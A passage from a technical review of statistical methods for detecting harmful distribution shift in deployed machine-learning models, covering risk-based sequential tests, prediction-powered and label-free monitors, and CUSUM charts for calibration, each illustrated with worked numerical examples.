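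| CUSUM on calibration | Yes | The designer chose the right kind of miscalibration |

Podkopaev and Ramdas track the error rate, or any other loss between 0 and 1, in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, such as five percentage points.
2. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper limit $U$ on the model's normal error rate.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began. It has to hold at all times together, with a chosen probability.
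4. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The labels can arrive late or in batches, but they must represent the images the model receives. They would not if a hospital took biopsies only from patients whose images the model had flagged.

Proving harm takes more labels than detecting a change. Suppose an object detector makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 reference frames, and mud then raises its error rate from 5% to 15%. The upper limit on the reference error rate is about 6.5%, so with a tolerance of five percentage points, the lower limit on the error rate during monitoring has to pass 11.5%. That takes very roughly 1,500 labelled frames, even when monitoring starts at the moment of the change. ADWIN, which looks for any change in the error rate, needed between 370 and 670 in the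 same example.

A long period of good performance makes the wait much longer, because step 3 averages over everything since monitoring began. If the mud arrives after 54,000 clean frames, the true average takes another 54,000 frames to pass 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the usual solution of restarting the test at every frame, which guarantees only a minimum average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a change detector for the same task whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

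*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of labels by having a second model guess the missing ones. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \text{guessed error rate, unlabelled images} + (\text{true} - \text{guessed error rate, labelled images}).$$

Suppose the second model's guessed labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, its guesses imply a rate of 9%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding this 5-point difference gives a corrected estimate of $8 + (14 - 9) = 13\%$. The correction removes the second model's bias, so the false-alarm guarantee does not depend on how accurate its guesses are.

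The gain was modest in an experiment on small photographs with increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. These monitors were allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which is high for practical use.

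Some systems, such as trajectory forecasters, get labels without any annotators.

### Alarming only beyond a tolerated deviation

Heinrichs avoids the long average by estimating quality around the present moment. The method fits a smooth curve $\tilde\mu(t)$ through recent measurements and compares it with a target $g$, such as an accuracy of 95%. In simplified form, the alarm comes when

$$|\tilde\mu(t) - g| > \Delta + c\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

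Here $\Delta$ is the tolerated deviation, $m$ is roughly the number of measurements the curve uses at that point, and $\hat\sigma$ is a standard deviation that allows for correlation between measurements. The constant $c$ depends on the permitted false-alarm probability and the length of the monitoring period.

With a target accuracy of 95%, a tolerance of one point, 1,000 independent labelled frames and $c = 4$, the margin for chance is about 2.8 points, so the alarm is raised when estimated accuracy falls below 91.2%. If results for neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the margin grows to about 12 points under the autoregressive model used earlier.

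The rule also responds to improvements, which Heinrichs considers worth investigating if they have no obvious cause. The guarantees hold only as the number of measurements becomes large, and they assume that quality changes smoothly, which is not the case when mud hits a lens between two frames. An operator without labels can apply the rule only to a substitute for accuracy, such as average confidence.

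### Estimating errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, need labels only before the model goes into use. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cutoff for the predicted error above which the monitor flags an input as difficult. At least 80% of flagged inputs must really have a high error, and the cutoff should catch as many high-error inputs as possible.
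3. During operation, track the share of inputs flagged, and subtract the share that was wrongly flagged in the labelled data.
4. Raise an alarm when a lower limit on the result exceeds the normal level.

The second model only has to separate difficult inputs from easy ones, so its predictions can be fairly poor. Suppose the monitor normally flags 10% of all frames, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. After mud hits the lens, it flags 25%. If the wrongly flagged share is still at most 2%, at least 23% of frames now have a high error. But if the mud only makes easy frames look difficult, the wrongly flagged share could rise to 17% while the correctly flagged share stays at 8%, and the monitor would raise a false alarm.

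The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of wrongly flagged inputs does not rise. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in only about half of cases on labeled data. When the share did rise, the increase was often below one percentage point, which a small tolerance can absorb. An unfamiliar kind of image could cause a larger increase.

They tested the method on photographs of faces, using a network that did poorly on men with blond hair. After 4,990 ordinary photographs, the stream switched almost entirely to photographs of blond men. The second model explained only 35% of the variation in errors, but the monitor behaved much like a version with access to the true errors. Simply averaging the predicted errors led to a much later alarm.

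The largest test on natural changes used US census records instead of images. Models trained on one state in 2014 made predictions for other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On health-survey data, a competing method called Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, compared with 74% for the monitor, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of the monitor's. Detectron trains a new model to agree with the old one on familiar data and disagree with it on new data, which can succeed even when the old model is still right.

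Badea and colleagues tested a simplified version of the error estimator in their X-ray study, and it predicted Brier losses no better than guessing. But their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, and they warn that this was not a fair test of the method.

### CUSUM on calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images to which it gives a 70% probability of containing a vehicle really do contain one. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, run a CUSUM that tests whether each prediction $p$ should be replaced by

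$$g(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma}.$$

A value of $\delta$ above 1 means that the event happens more often than predicted, and $\gamma$ below 1 means that the model is overconfident. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the risk-adjusted CUSUM that *FAMOS* used for X-ray findings. Each labelled image adds the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell = y\log\frac{g(p)}{p} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-g(p)}{1-p},$$

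where $y$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

To test for overconfidence, a designer can set $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which lowers a prediction of 99% to 91%. The sum then falls by 0.09 if the image contains a vehicle and rises by 2.21 if it does not, so a few confident mistakes can raise an alarm.

Franck and colleagues trained a network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 images of familiar types, then raised one after 47 images of planes and birds. The first 8,000 images were a lenient test because the researchers had calibrated the predictions on those same images. The later images were all of unfamiliar types, whereas in practice such images would probably arrive mixed with familiar ones.

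Of four charts run on this change, only the two designed for overconfidence and for more vehicles than predicted detected it. The other two were designed for underconfidence and for fewer vehicles than predicted. An operator who does not know what will go wrong has to run several charts.

Good calibration also does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose a network classifies a set of images with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. If fog lowers both its confidence and its accuracy to 60%, it makes eight times as many mistakes but is still perfectly calibrated, so a calibration chart would not detect the change.

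### Harm that the outputs do not reveal

A model can make many more mistakes while the distribution of its outputs stays the same, so a monitor that compares output distributions can miss the decline in accuracy.

A classifier can make more mistakes without any change in the distribution of its outputs. For example, it might be shown 500 vehicles and 500 animals, give 500 of the images a 90% probability of being a vehicle and the other 500 a 10% probability, and be wrong about 100 of them. If 100 vehicles then move from 90% to 10% and 100 animals move from 10% to 90%, there are still 500 images at each value, so no test on the distribution of outputs can detect a change, but the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 300. A network that had never seen planes or birds might do something similar if it mistook planes for animals and birds for vehicles. Franck and colleagues' experiment would be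 a good place to look for this, but they did not publish the distribution of predictions before and after the change.

A pure concept shift, which no monitor without labels can detect, is an even simpler counterexample.

It is harder to find a documented case in which changes to real images caused more mistakes without altering the distribution of outputs. The closest is the noisy-photograph experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, where a monitor without labels never raised an alarm, although the error rate had passed the limit. But the outputs may have changed too, and the monitor's safety margins may have been too wide to detect it.

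The output monitor of Badea and colleagues missed 45% of the most severe image changes, but severity here means how strongly the image was altered, and some strong alterations barely worsened predictions. In their data, the shift in average probability tracked the worsening of the Brier score very closely, so output monitoring worked well for that kind of damage. But as described earlier, confidence fell much less for unfamiliar subtypes of known objects than for equally harmful visible corruption.

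Badea and colleagues therefore recommend that staff respond to a feature alarm alone by checking the scanner and the image processing. Staff should withdraw or recalibrate the model only if the outputs, the late labels or a rule agreed in advance support doing so.

Staff can also use drift alarms to decide when to collect labels, as Kore and colleagues suggest. Suppose a hospital's model normally makes mistakes on 5% of images, and the hospital wants to know if this rate has doubled. After each alarm, staff label 200 randomly chosen recent images and take action if the model got at least 16 wrong. This would catch a doubling about 86% of the time, and a model with its normal error rate would fail the check less than 5% of the time. Even with one alarm a month, the hospital would label only 2,400 images a year. It would also need to label some images at regular intervals, because a concept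 shift that leaves the images unchanged would not trigger an alarm.
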